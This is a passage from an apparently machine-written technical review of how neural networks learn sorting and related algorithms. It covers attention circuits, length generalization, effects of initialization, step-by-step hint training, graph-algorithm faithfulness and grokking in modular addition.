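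The bound reaches the second attention layer through the first layer's MLP. When Gatmiry and colleagues fed the second attention layer only that MLP's output, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05 per cent in 13 of 15 two-stage networks. The other two networks also used the rest of the residual stream.

A bound makes the second layer's task easier because its scores only have to be in the right order within a narrow window, rather than across the whole vocabulary as in a one-layer network. The scores are indeed smoother within these windows than the first layer's scores are across the full range.

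Two-stage networks also attend to fewer candidate tokens. The table shows how many tokens receive more than 4 per cent of the attention in the first layer, averaged over output positions.

| List length | Two-stage, first layer | Single-stage, first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | about 1.5 | about 3.6 |
| Eight times the training length | 3.1 | 8.7 |

The second layer of the two-stage networks also starts at about 1.5 candidates, but its count grows faster and reaches about 6 at sixteen times the training length.

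The upper bound is the less well supported of the two explanations. When the forced number was only slightly above the current one, the second layer no longer kept to the window, and in very long lists the next number is nearly always that close. The bound therefore cannot explain accuracy on the longest lists, which must depend mostly on the division by gap size. The experiments also show that the bound can shift the second layer's attention, but they do not measure how much accuracy would fall without it.

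### More heads and more layers

Single-stage networks fail on long lists only when each layer has one head. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer networks with two heads per layer and a 64-dimensional embedding. All of them were single-stage, and all generalized to longer lists. Single-layer networks also generalized with two heads, but not with one.

Two heads in the same layer cannot pass an upper bound to each other, so length generalization does not require one layer to prepare the search for the next. A second head seems to be enough, whichever layer it is in. One possible reason is vocabulary-splitting, which let each head in the one-layer network described earlier keep precise scores over a narrower range, but nobody has yet shown that this is what helps on longer lists.

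The networks with four layers and one head per layer fell into four types, which needed only the first one, the first two, the first three or all four attention layers. When the starting weights had the same scale in every layer, none of the 50 networks relied on the first layer alone, although one layer would have been enough. When the later layers started with smaller weights, 14 of the 50 did, and those 14 were the only networks that failed to generalize. The explanations for two-layer networks did not fit the deeper networks well, since these showed neither a clean division by gap size nor a set of candidates that shrank from layer to layer.

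### Steering by the starting weights

A network's class depends on its starting weights, and Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control it. The initialization scale is the standard deviation of a layer's random starting weights. The researchers trained 100 networks in each setting on lists of 16 numbers from a range of 128.

| Scale of the first layer | Scale of the second layer | Two-stage networks |
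|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The steered networks usually generalize as expected for their class. But if the second layer starts too large, some two-stage networks come to depend on it too heavily, divide the gaps less cleanly, and do worse on long lists.

Larger starting weights produce larger initial gradients, so the layer with the larger weights may develop useful structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes involved, little error remains for the second to correct. In single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number that the network then outputs, which fits this account. Gatmiry and colleagues call the account plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

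In at least one related case, the circuit a network learns depends on more than which layer starts with larger weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied attention-only transformers with three layers. The task was to find an earlier copy of the current token and output the token that followed it. Any two of the three layers can do this together, so three circuits compete. They varied two starting weights and found sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. The circuit in the first and third layers benefited from a larger starting value of a weight it did not use, apparently because that weight strengthened a second circuit that held back the third.

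The difficulty of the task also affects which procedure a network learns. With lists of 16, nearly all of the sorting networks were single-stage when the vocabulary had 64 numbers, and most were two-stage when it had 512. Wider embeddings made two-stage networks less common. With a vocabulary of 256, every network was two-stage at 32 dimensions and none was at 80. Networks seem to learn to use the second layer when a single head could not easily tell neighbouring numbers apart.

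The scale of both layers together had a less regular effect. When it was very small, the two classes were about equally common, and when it was very large, nearly all networks were single-stage. In between, which class was more common depended on the exact scale.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Sorting has such a program, but these results show that training does not reliably produce a solution that works at every length.

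### When the simpler solution generalizes better

Spare layers do not always help with longer inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues tested two related tasks, and on one of them spare layers made performance worse.

In minimum-finding, the network outputs only the smallest number in the list. The networks trained on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again, only some networks used the second attention layer, but this time the networks that didn't use it generalized better.

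The two classes fail on different lists. Two-stage networks do badly when many numbers lie close to the minimum. Single-stage networks cope better with such crowding but worse with repeated numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a reason for the trouble with repeats. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$, and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has a score of $a_2$. Together the copies receive attention in proportion to $n e^{a_2}$, so the minimum receives more only if

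$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

Ten copies of a rival require a margin of 2.3, and a hundred require 4.6. If the head copies what it attends to, $n$ different rivals are less of a problem than $n$ copies of one rival, because attention to different numbers raises $n$ separate logits. The minimum still gets the largest logit as long as its score is the highest.

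The second layer may help a network reach the larger margin, which would explain why two-stage networks handle some repeats better. This is also a hypothesis, and it does not explain why the same networks fail when many different numbers are near the minimum.

As lists get longer, their values become crowded long before they repeat often. With 16 numbers, the smallest values are about 240 apart on average. With 256 numbers, they are about 16 apart, but each possible value still occurs on average once in every 16 lists. The weakness of the two-stage networks therefore matters sooner.

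The other task is greedy coin denomination. The network receives a set of coin values and a target, repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits, and outputs what remains each time. With coins of 12, 5 and 1 and a target of 15, the correct output is 3, 2, 1, 0. (The task is to follow the greedy rule, even though three coins of 5 would be fewer.) At each step, the network must find the nearest coin at or below the remainder, so the search runs in the opposite direction from sorting. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better to larger sets of coins, but the correlation was weaker and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

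Whether the simpler solution generalizes better thus depends on which of its weaknesses longer inputs expose.

### Keeping attention sharp on longer lists

The $\log n$ margin is one case of a general problem with softmax. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all attention scores stay between fixed limits $m$ and $M$, the attention on every item must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. No item can receive more than $e^{M-m}/n$, so with limits 5 apart, an item in a list of 1,000 can get at most 15 per cent. The theorem does not force a sorting network to fail on lists without repeats, because they cannot be longer than the vocabulary, but lists with repeats have no such limit.

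In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of up to 20 numbers between 1 and 100, with repeats allowed. Most of the lists had five numbers or fewer. Even after training on 160 million lists, the networks correctly sorted less than 1 per cent of lists of 100 numbers.

Awasthi and Gupta studied how one network worked by comparing its activations with the vectors for each input and output token. For the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the activations at the separator aligned most strongly with the vector for 5, the smallest number, after the first attention layer. At the 43 in the output, the activations aligned with the vectors for both 43 and 78 after the second attention layer. The final MLP then removed the 43 and left 78, the next number in the sorted list.

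Gatmiry and colleagues note that this resembles their two-stage solution. The resemblance is suggestive, but the evidence for it comes from reading activations, not from removing a layer. The result also shows that a network can compute successors in its second layer and still fail on long lists. One reason may be that its training data included many short lists, since two-stage networks generalized unevenly when Gatmiry and colleagues trained them on short lists.

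Awasthi and Gupta improved the results by training the network on a second task alongside sorting, a method they call task hinting. The hints are separate problems, not intermediate states as in the CLRS benchmark. When the second task was to find the successor of a given number, accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52.4 per cent. It reached 92.6 per cent when a tenth of the training lists also contained many repeats. With a counting task instead, the network did worse than with no extra task, even though counting might be expected to help with repeats. Awasthi and Gupta conjecture that an extra task helps most when it matches the procedure the network already tends to learn.

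Their other change was to multiply all attention scores by $\beta \ln n$, where $n$ is the length of the sequence and the network learns $\beta$. Without any extra task, this raised accuracy on lists of 100 from zero to 45.2 per cent. The argument about repeats shows why it should help. After the change, the minimum outweighs $n$ copies of a rival if

$$\beta \ln n \,(a_1 - a_2) > \ln n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \beta\,(a_1 - a_2) > 1$$

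The length cancels out, so a margin that is large enough for short lists is also large enough for long ones.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) tests a new attention layer on sets of items that each have a class and a priority. The correct answer is the class of the item with the highest priority. On sets of 4,096 items, a previously published softmax network is right 22.6 per cent of the time. The new layer, trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, is right at least 99.95 per cent of the time at every size up to 16,384.

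The layer compares the priorities with one another and, at test time, makes an all-or-nothing choice instead of taking a weighted average as softmax does. Neither change is enough alone. At 4,096 items, a softmax network with the all-or-nothing choice reached 36.3 per cent, and a network that compared priorities but kept soft weights reached 42 per cent.

### Alphabetizing in four architectures

The networks compared above are all transformers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (August 2026) trained ten networks of each of four kinds to put lists of one to six letters into alphabetical order. One kind was a multi-layer perceptron, which passes the whole list through layers of ordinary neurons. The others were a recurrent network, a transformer, and a transformer whose second half received only a single vector from the first.

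Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into one or more vectors, and a decoder, which produces the sorted list from them. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know what information the encoder keeps. They approximated its vectors with the formula

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for the $i$-th letter, $r_i$ is a vector for its role in the list, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. They then gave the decoder the approximation instead of the real encoding, and counted how many lists still came out right.

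A role can be a letter's position in the list, its place in alphabetical order or the identity of its neighbours. If every letter has the same role, the sum records only how many times each letter occurs. This order-free version failed badly on networks trained to copy or reverse a list, because those tasks depend on the original order. It worked at least reasonably well on the alphabetizing networks in all four architectures.

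For most architectures, a version with positions worked even better, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that the encodings retain some information about input order. Part of the improvement could instead come from information about the list's length, which each of their position roles includes because it counts from both ends of the list.

| Architecture | Role that fitted best | Lists still correct |
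|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | Place in alphabetical order | 97.9% |
| Recurrent network | Neighbouring letters | 93.5% |
| Transformer | Place in alphabetical order | 87.1% |
| Transformer with a single vector | Neighbouring letters | 97.9% |

The formula fits the recurrent network and the ordinary transformer noticeably less well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may follow the formula only roughly or may combine several kinds of role.

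The four architectures therefore keep the same information from the input, at least approximately, but they may sort in different ways. Letter counts are enough for bucket sort, but a decoder could also use them to find the next letter of the alphabet that appears in the input, much as the successor rule does. The experiment replaced the encoder's output and did not examine the decoder's steps.

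## Does a network taught or rewarded step by step follow the textbook algorithm?

Most of the sorting networks described so far learned only from the final sorted lists, so their training did not favour bubble sort or any other procedure. A researcher who wants a network to use a particular algorithm can train it on the algorithm's intermediate steps or restrict it to the algorithm's moves. Whether the network then follows the algorithm depends largely on whether it can reach the right answer some other way.

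### Early networks trained on execution traces

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) taught a recurrent network to run bubble sort by training it on execution traces, which record every call a program makes. The main routine calls a second routine to make one pass over the list, and that routine calls a third to compare two neighbours and swap them if necessary. At each step, the network receives the current routine and the numbers under two pointers, and it outputs the next call. The numbers stay on an external scratch pad, where only these calls can move them, so the network cannot produce a sorted list without carrying out the steps.

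After training on 1,216 traces for lists of 2 to 20 digits, the network could sort lists of up to about 60 digits. To do this, it needed a third pointer, which counts the passes, and a signal that marks the ends of the list. On longer lists, its passes had the wrong number of steps. An ordinary recurrent network, trained on the same number of examples without traces, failed beyond length 25.

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) argued that such networks come to depend on irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. When a routine loops over a list longer than those in training, the network's hidden state passes through new sequences. They rewrote the training traces so that a routine handles one step and then calls itself to do the rest. The hidden state resets to zero at every call, so each call looks the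 same however long the list is.

They trained the network on 100 traces of lists with only two numbers, then tested it on 30 random lists of each length:

| Training traces | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| One recursive call | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Three recursive calls | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

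Recursion also makes it possible to prove that a network will sort lists of any length correctly. In bubble sort, the network observes two digits and a flag that marks the end of the run. Each digit can take ten values or be replaced by the end-of-list marker, so there are at most 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible observations. Each call also runs for a fixed number of steps, so a finite set of tests can cover every situation the network could face. Cai and colleagues ran such tests for quicksort and a variant of bubble sort, and the networks made the correct call every time. No sorting transformer in the previous sections has such a guarantee. But the designers had supplied the routines and the pointers, and in quicksort they also gave the network the result of each comparison.

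In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained a standard transformer on selection sort with lists of up to eight numbers, showing it the partly sorted output at every stage. It correctly sorted fewer than 10 per cent of lists of 100 numbers. Its attention blurred after about eight outputs, and it often repeated the same number.

Yan and colleagues added a mask that hides the numbers already in the output. Each time the network outputs a number, it also points to that number's position in the list, and a small learned component updates the mask. Attention then only has to find the smallest visible number. With the mask, the network sorted every test list of 25, 50, 75 and 100 numbers. A version for merge sort learned to merge two sorted lists by moving a pointer along each, and it was equally accurate.

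### Hints that a network can ignore

The hints in the CLRS benchmark constrain a network less than these traces do, because the network computes its final answer from vectors it carries forward for each number in the list. If it predicts the hints badly, its hint loss stays high, but it can still sort.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and recorded the final-output loss and the hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell sharply, while the hint loss hardly changed. The accuracy of a representative hint was low throughout.

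Mylonas and Spyropoulos then took the decoder that normally produces the final answer and applied it after every step, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. The decoded list was already fully sorted for 5 inputs at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort finishes 5 of these lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. At step 4 it has put only the first few numbers in order. They call the network's behaviour rush-to-output.

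The experiment does not show what procedure the network uses instead. Information can pass between every pair of numbers at each step, so the network could compute ranks in a single step, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test this.

Part of the sorting may also happen in the decoder. CLRS decoders can compare nodes in pairs (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*), and Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, note that they do a surprising amount of computation. The decoder gives the sorted order by pointing each number to the largest number below it. It might be able to work this out from vectors that represent each number's size in a convenient form. An early sorted list would then show that the order is easy to compute from the vectors, but the network could still be following the steps of insertion sort. The low hint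 accuracy is more direct evidence that it is not.

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained CLRS networks for only 10,000 steps by default, so longer training might improve the hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found more signs of a sequential procedure when they tested insertion sort on lists of 64 numbers. Their hint-trained network updated its pointers in a partly sequential order, while a network trained without hints settled almost all of its pointers in the first few steps. However, the hint-trained network related its pointers poorly to its final output, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that a network may treat the hints as a separate task.

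Rodionov and Prokhorenkova got good results without hints. They trained a network to form similar vectors for any two lists whose numbers are in the same relative order, because a comparison sort treats such lists identically. The network scored 98.7 per cent on sorting, compared with 95.2 per cent for the best earlier method. But these scores are for individual pointers, and if errors were independent, 98.7 per cent would mean that only about 43 per cent of 64-number lists were completely correct.

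A model that writes out its steps as text can also give a right answer after wrong steps. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested this with A*, an algorithm that finds a short route by exploring the most promising positions first. The transformers had 15 million to 175 million parameters and were trained on correct A* traces, or records of the algorithm's steps, for mazes of 30 by 30 squares. At every size, the models often gave a correct route after an invalid trace. *Position* (2025) reports that further training with rewards for correct routes improved the routes without necessarily making the traces more valid. The routes improved even in models that had been trained on irrelevant traces.

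### A network built to follow insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos went on to design a network that cannot carry free vectors from one step to the next. It arranges the list as a chain of positions. Between steps, each position keeps only its number and one of six roles, which follow the variables in a standard insertion-sort program:

- $k$ marks the number being inserted, which moves left.
- $i$ marks the number immediately to the left of $k$.
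- $j$ marks the position where the current insertion began.
- "Next $j$" marks the position where the next insertion will begin.
- At the start of an insertion, one position is both $j$ and $k$.
- All other positions have no role.

In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the first three numbers are already in order, and the next task is to insert the 3.

| Step | List | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Comparison |
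|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 4 6 3 7 | – | – | $i$ | $j$ and $k$ | next $j$ | 6 > 3, swap |
| 2 | 2 4 3 6 7 | – | $i$ | $k$ | $j$ | next $j$ | 4 > 3, swap |
| 3 | 2 3 4 6 7 | $i$ | $k$ | – | $j$ | next $j$ | 2 < 3, stop |
| 4 | 2 3 4 6 7 | – | – | – | $i$ | $j$ and $k$ | 6 < 7, stop |

Each step has four parts.

1. Ordinary code compares every pair of neighbours and passes the results to the network.
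2. For each pair, a small MLP takes the two roles and the comparison and decides whether a number should move. It controls a gate $g_{mv}$, which is 1 if position $v$ should take the number at position $m$ and 0 otherwise. The new number at $v$ is

$$s_v' = \sum_m g_{mv}\, s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_m g_{mv}\Big) s_v$$

In step 1, the gates between positions 3 and 4 open in both directions, so the 6 and the 3 swap. All the other gates stay closed, so the other numbers stay where they are.

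3. An extra node, connected to the whole chain, collects information from all the pairs and sends a summary to every position. Position 5 needs this in step 3, when it has to take over the role of $j$. The 3 has stopped at position 2, too far away for position 5 to detect through its neighbours.
4. Each position combines the summary with its neighbours' roles and computes its own next role as a code of four bits. The network then discards all its other activations.

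During training, the network receives the correct numbers and roles at each step and learns to predict the next ones. In testing, it continues from its own predictions. After training only on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and every role it predicted matched insertion sort. A random list of 16 needs 60 swaps on average and a list of 128 needs about 4,060, so the learned rule works over much longer runs than those in training.

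This is much better evidence of insertion sort than a correct final list would be. The network's only memory is the numbers and their roles, so its later steps have to depend on them. But unlike the recursive networks, this one has no proof that covers lists of every length. The extra node uses softmax over all pairs in the chain, and the number of pairs grows with the list.

The network needed one more training signal, at the extra node, for whether the current insertion had ended. Without it, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The roles and comparisons already contained this information, but the network did not learn to use it from training on the correct numbers and roles.

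Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge how much of insertion sort they had built in:

- The chain allows a number to move only one place per step.
- The comparisons are exact and come from outside the network.
- The roles correspond to the algorithm's own variables.
- A fixed formula moves the numbers, so the learned parts never have to represent them.
- Training supplies the correct state at every step and a signal for the end of each insertion.

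The network only has to learn something close to a short table of rules, such as swapping when the number at $i$ is larger than the number at $k$. The experiment shows that gradient descent can learn such a table exactly, but it gives little evidence about whether a network with more freedom would learn insertion sort.

### Agents rewarded for sorting by swaps

Bhalla and colleagues trained their 475 networks by reinforcement learning, without examples of an algorithm's steps. In this method, a network, called an agent, tries actions and receives rewards. The agent earns 1 point for a swap that puts the list in order and loses 0.001 for any swap that doesn't. Each agent has a single attention head and no MLP.

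The agents may only swap neighbours, as bubble sort does, so part of the resemblance to bubble sort comes from the environment. Only the order of the swaps can show which procedure an agent follows, because an agent that swaps only out-of-order neighbours needs as many swaps to sort a list as bubble sort or insertion sort. Each such swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs in the list by exactly one.

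Bhalla and colleagues found that, in the agents that sort accurately, the attention scores at the last position roughly follow the numerical order of the list. With a large enough embedding, the scores put about 87 per cent of pairs in the right order for six-number lists and 78 per cent for eight-number lists, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. The agents also usually swap the neighbouring numbers whose scores differ most. They do this in 76.2 per cent of moves on six-number lists and 76.8 per cent on eight-number lists, and in more than 92 per cent of moves they choose one of the two pairs with the largest differences.

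For example, if the list is 3, 1, 6, 2, 5, 4 and the scores rise evenly with the numbers, the largest drop is from 6 to 2. The agent therefore swaps 6 and 2 first. Bubble sort goes from left to right, so it starts by swapping 3 and 1.

No weights would let these agents run bubble sort exactly, because they choose each swap from the current list alone. Bubble sort's next swap also depends on how far the current pass has gone, so the same list can require different swaps. Starting from 3, 1, 6, 2, 5, 4, its first two swaps produce 1, 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, and it then swaps the 6 and the 5. If it had started from 1, 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, it would have swapped the 3 and the 2 first. An agent can reproduce insertion sort's swaps, however, by always swapping the leftmost pair that is out of order. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many of the agents' moves fit that rule.

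The largest-difference rule fits better than chance, but about a quarter of the agents' moves do not follow it. If the scores were in perfect order and an agent chose at random among the correct swaps, it would pick the largest drop in about 45 per cent of six-number lists and 31 per cent of eight-number lists. On six-number lists, 99.2 per cent of the agents with an embedding dimension above 16 never choose a wrong swap, so most of the moves that break the rule must still be correct.

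The scores also put about 2 of the 15 pairs in a six-number list in the wrong order, yet the agents choose correctly, so they probably use something besides the last row of attention scores. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether changing the scores changes the chosen swap, so the evidence for the rule is correlational.

### Faithfulness on graph algorithms

Researchers have studied the same question with algorithms that search a graph. Breadth-first search starts from one node and reaches all the nodes one link away, then those two links away, and so on. The Bellman-Ford update mentioned earlier can be written as

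$$d_v \leftarrow \min_u \,(d_u + w_{uv})$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the link between $u$ and $v$, and $d_u$ is the shortest distance found so far from the start to $u$. Both algorithms suit graph neural networks, in which every node updates its vector using information from its neighbours.

Saldyt and Kambhampati set the weights of such networks directly so that they run breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford exactly, then compared these compiled networks with trained ones. They also trained networks on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back. The table shows average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training.

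| Algorithm | Trained with intermediate steps | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The intermediate steps were clearly not necessary. The table does not prove that they hurt performance, because some of the runs with steps used other training settings, which lowered the averages for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford.

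Networks trained on the steps predicted them well only at the beginning of a run. Their attention slightly resembled the compiled networks' attention at first, then diverged. Across many trained networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and how faithfully it followed the algorithm. Comparing attention is a strict test, since a network might run the same algorithm with different attention. Saldyt and Kambhampati also point out that a network may keep track of the nodes it has reached but fail to decode that information into the predicted steps.

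They suggest that training by gradient descent works best for algorithms that can do many steps in parallel. Depth-first search is hard to run in parallel, and its low score does not seem to come from longer or more complicated traces. When they made the traces for breadth-first search artificially long, the networks still reached 92.9 per cent, and simplifying the traces for depth-first search left accuracy at 11.7 per cent. Insertion sort also works one step at a time, but sorting has parallel solutions such as ranking. If the suggestion is right, we could expect networks trained on insertion sort to move towards a parallel solution, and the early sorted lists seem to indicate that they do.

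Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that under certain conditions a trained network must run Bellman-Ford. Their networks always take a minimum over neighbours, with learned functions before and after it. In the simplest case, one update is

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_u \sigma(a\,x_u + c\,w_{uv} + b_1) + b_2\Big)$$

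where $x_u$ is the current distance at node $u$, $\sigma$ is ReLU, and $a$, $c$, $w_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the only weights. This matches a Bellman-Ford step if $w_2 a = w_2 c = 1$ and $w_2 b_1 + b_2 = 0$. Nerem and colleagues show that a small enough error on eight tiny graphs, each with one or two links, forces the weights close to these conditions. The network must then be nearly correct on graphs of any size.

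For larger networks, the proof adds a penalty to the loss for each nonzero weight. Solving some of the training graphs accurately requires a minimum number of nonzero weights, which is just enough to run Bellman-Ford. A network with nearly the lowest possible loss therefore has no spare weights for another method.

In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights instead, which is easier to optimise. A network trained on two Bellman-Ford steps had a test error of 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. When they ran each network three times in a row on graphs with 1,000 nodes, to cover six steps, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it.

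This network learned the algorithm from training data that gave only the distances after both steps, without supervision of the state in between. The built-in minimum and the penalty left few other solutions available. The theorem applies once the loss is low enough, but it does not guarantee that training will reach such a loss.

A network can fit every intermediate step, or "hint", in training and still not learn the right algorithm. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 networks on breadth-first search, using the set of nodes reached so far as the hint. Six of them reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on larger graphs that were deep and densely connected. After a number of correct steps, they marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One network made no mistakes until step 16, and by step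 17 it had marked every node in the graph.

In 99 per cent of the training graphs, no node is more than five links from the start, so the hints give almost no guidance on how the network should behave in later steps. The failures came from the hidden state that each node carries between steps. Resetting it to zero every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, fixed five of the six networks. Unusually high values of one input, the number of links at each node, triggered the failures, although breadth-first search does not need this input. Holding it at a typical value removed every failure in these networks, and so did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. Some of the benchmark's own networks failed in a similar way without any such input, starting from a fixed step on both sparse and dense graphs.

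## What have other algorithmic tasks shown?

Besides sorting, the algorithmic task researchers have studied most closely is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. In general, a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$, written $(a+b) \bmod p$. As in sorting, the numbers are bare tokens, but there are only $p^2$ possible inputs, so a researcher can train the network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

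### Generalizing long after memorising

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, chose $p = 113$, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) and then, after about 10,000, rose to nearly 100 per cent.

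Grokking is sudden generalization long after a network has memorized its training examples. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. Networks trained to sort fresh lists at every step cannot show it, because they have no fixed set of examples to memorize.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure the network had learned by the end of training. It has three steps, which the network carries out in parallel at several frequencies $k$. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$.

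1. The embedding turns each input into a point on a circle. The number $a$ becomes $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, so its angle is $w_k a$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of the two angles. Writing $\alpha$ for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, they use the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

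$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$ and add up the results over the frequencies. Apart from a weight on each frequency, the logit of $c$ is

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. Using angles on a circle accounts for the remainder, because going past $p$ brings the angle back to where it started.

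When $p = 5$, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the position of 2. At frequency 2, all the angles double. This gives the following logits.

| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
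| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 0.69 higher than the next-highest answers. Adding the second frequency raises the margin to 2.5 over every wrong answer, because the two waves peak together only at the correct one.

A single frequency is much less useful when $p$ is larger. With $p = 113$ and $k = 14$, a candidate that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer, but at $k = 35$ it scores −0.99. The network of Nanda and colleagues relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and this candidate about 1.4.

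The second step needs products of cosines, which a network that only adds and applies ReLU does not compute directly but can approximate. When ReLU acts on a sum of two cosines, its output contains a component that depends on the sum of their angles, along with unwanted terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the unwanted terms average out over many neurons in a ReLU network with no attention. In this network, neuron $d$ receives $\cos(w a + \phi_1) + \cos(w b + \phi_2)$ and affects the logit of $c$ in proportion to $\cos(w c + \phi_1 + \phi_2)$. With random offsets $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ for each neuron, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

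### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first suspected this procedure when they saw periodic patterns in the weights. With $p = 113$ there are 56 possible frequencies. Only six had appreciable size in the embedding, and five of those mattered later in the network. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 each responded mostly to one frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines of the predicted form explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

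A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so they removed frequencies from the logits and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

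*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) added a control with randomly chosen frequencies, using networks with two hidden layers of ReLU neurons and $p = 31$. Accuracy was 97 per cent when only the eight strongest of the 15 input frequencies were kept, compared with 58 per cent for eight random ones. The cosine formula explained only 57 per cent of the variation in these networks' logits, much less than in the transformer, but the formula alone classified every unseen pair correctly.

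The ablations are strong evidence that the answer depends on these frequencies. They give less information about how the network computes the angle of $a + b$ from the angles of $a$ and $b$.

### What changes before accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could check how much the network was using them earlier in training. They computed the loss with only the key frequencies left in the logits, and the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed.

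| Epochs | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs | It answers them well even without the key frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation circuit forms | Removing the key frequencies does more and more damage on the training pairs, while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | The total size of the weights drops sharply, and so does the loss on unseen pairs |

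The network has therefore largely learned the general procedure before its accuracy on unseen pairs rises. Until the last stage, the memorised answers add enough noise to make its answers on those pairs unreliable. Weight decay seems to drive the change, because it penalises large weights and the rotation circuit does the same job with smaller ones. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together rather than one after the other.

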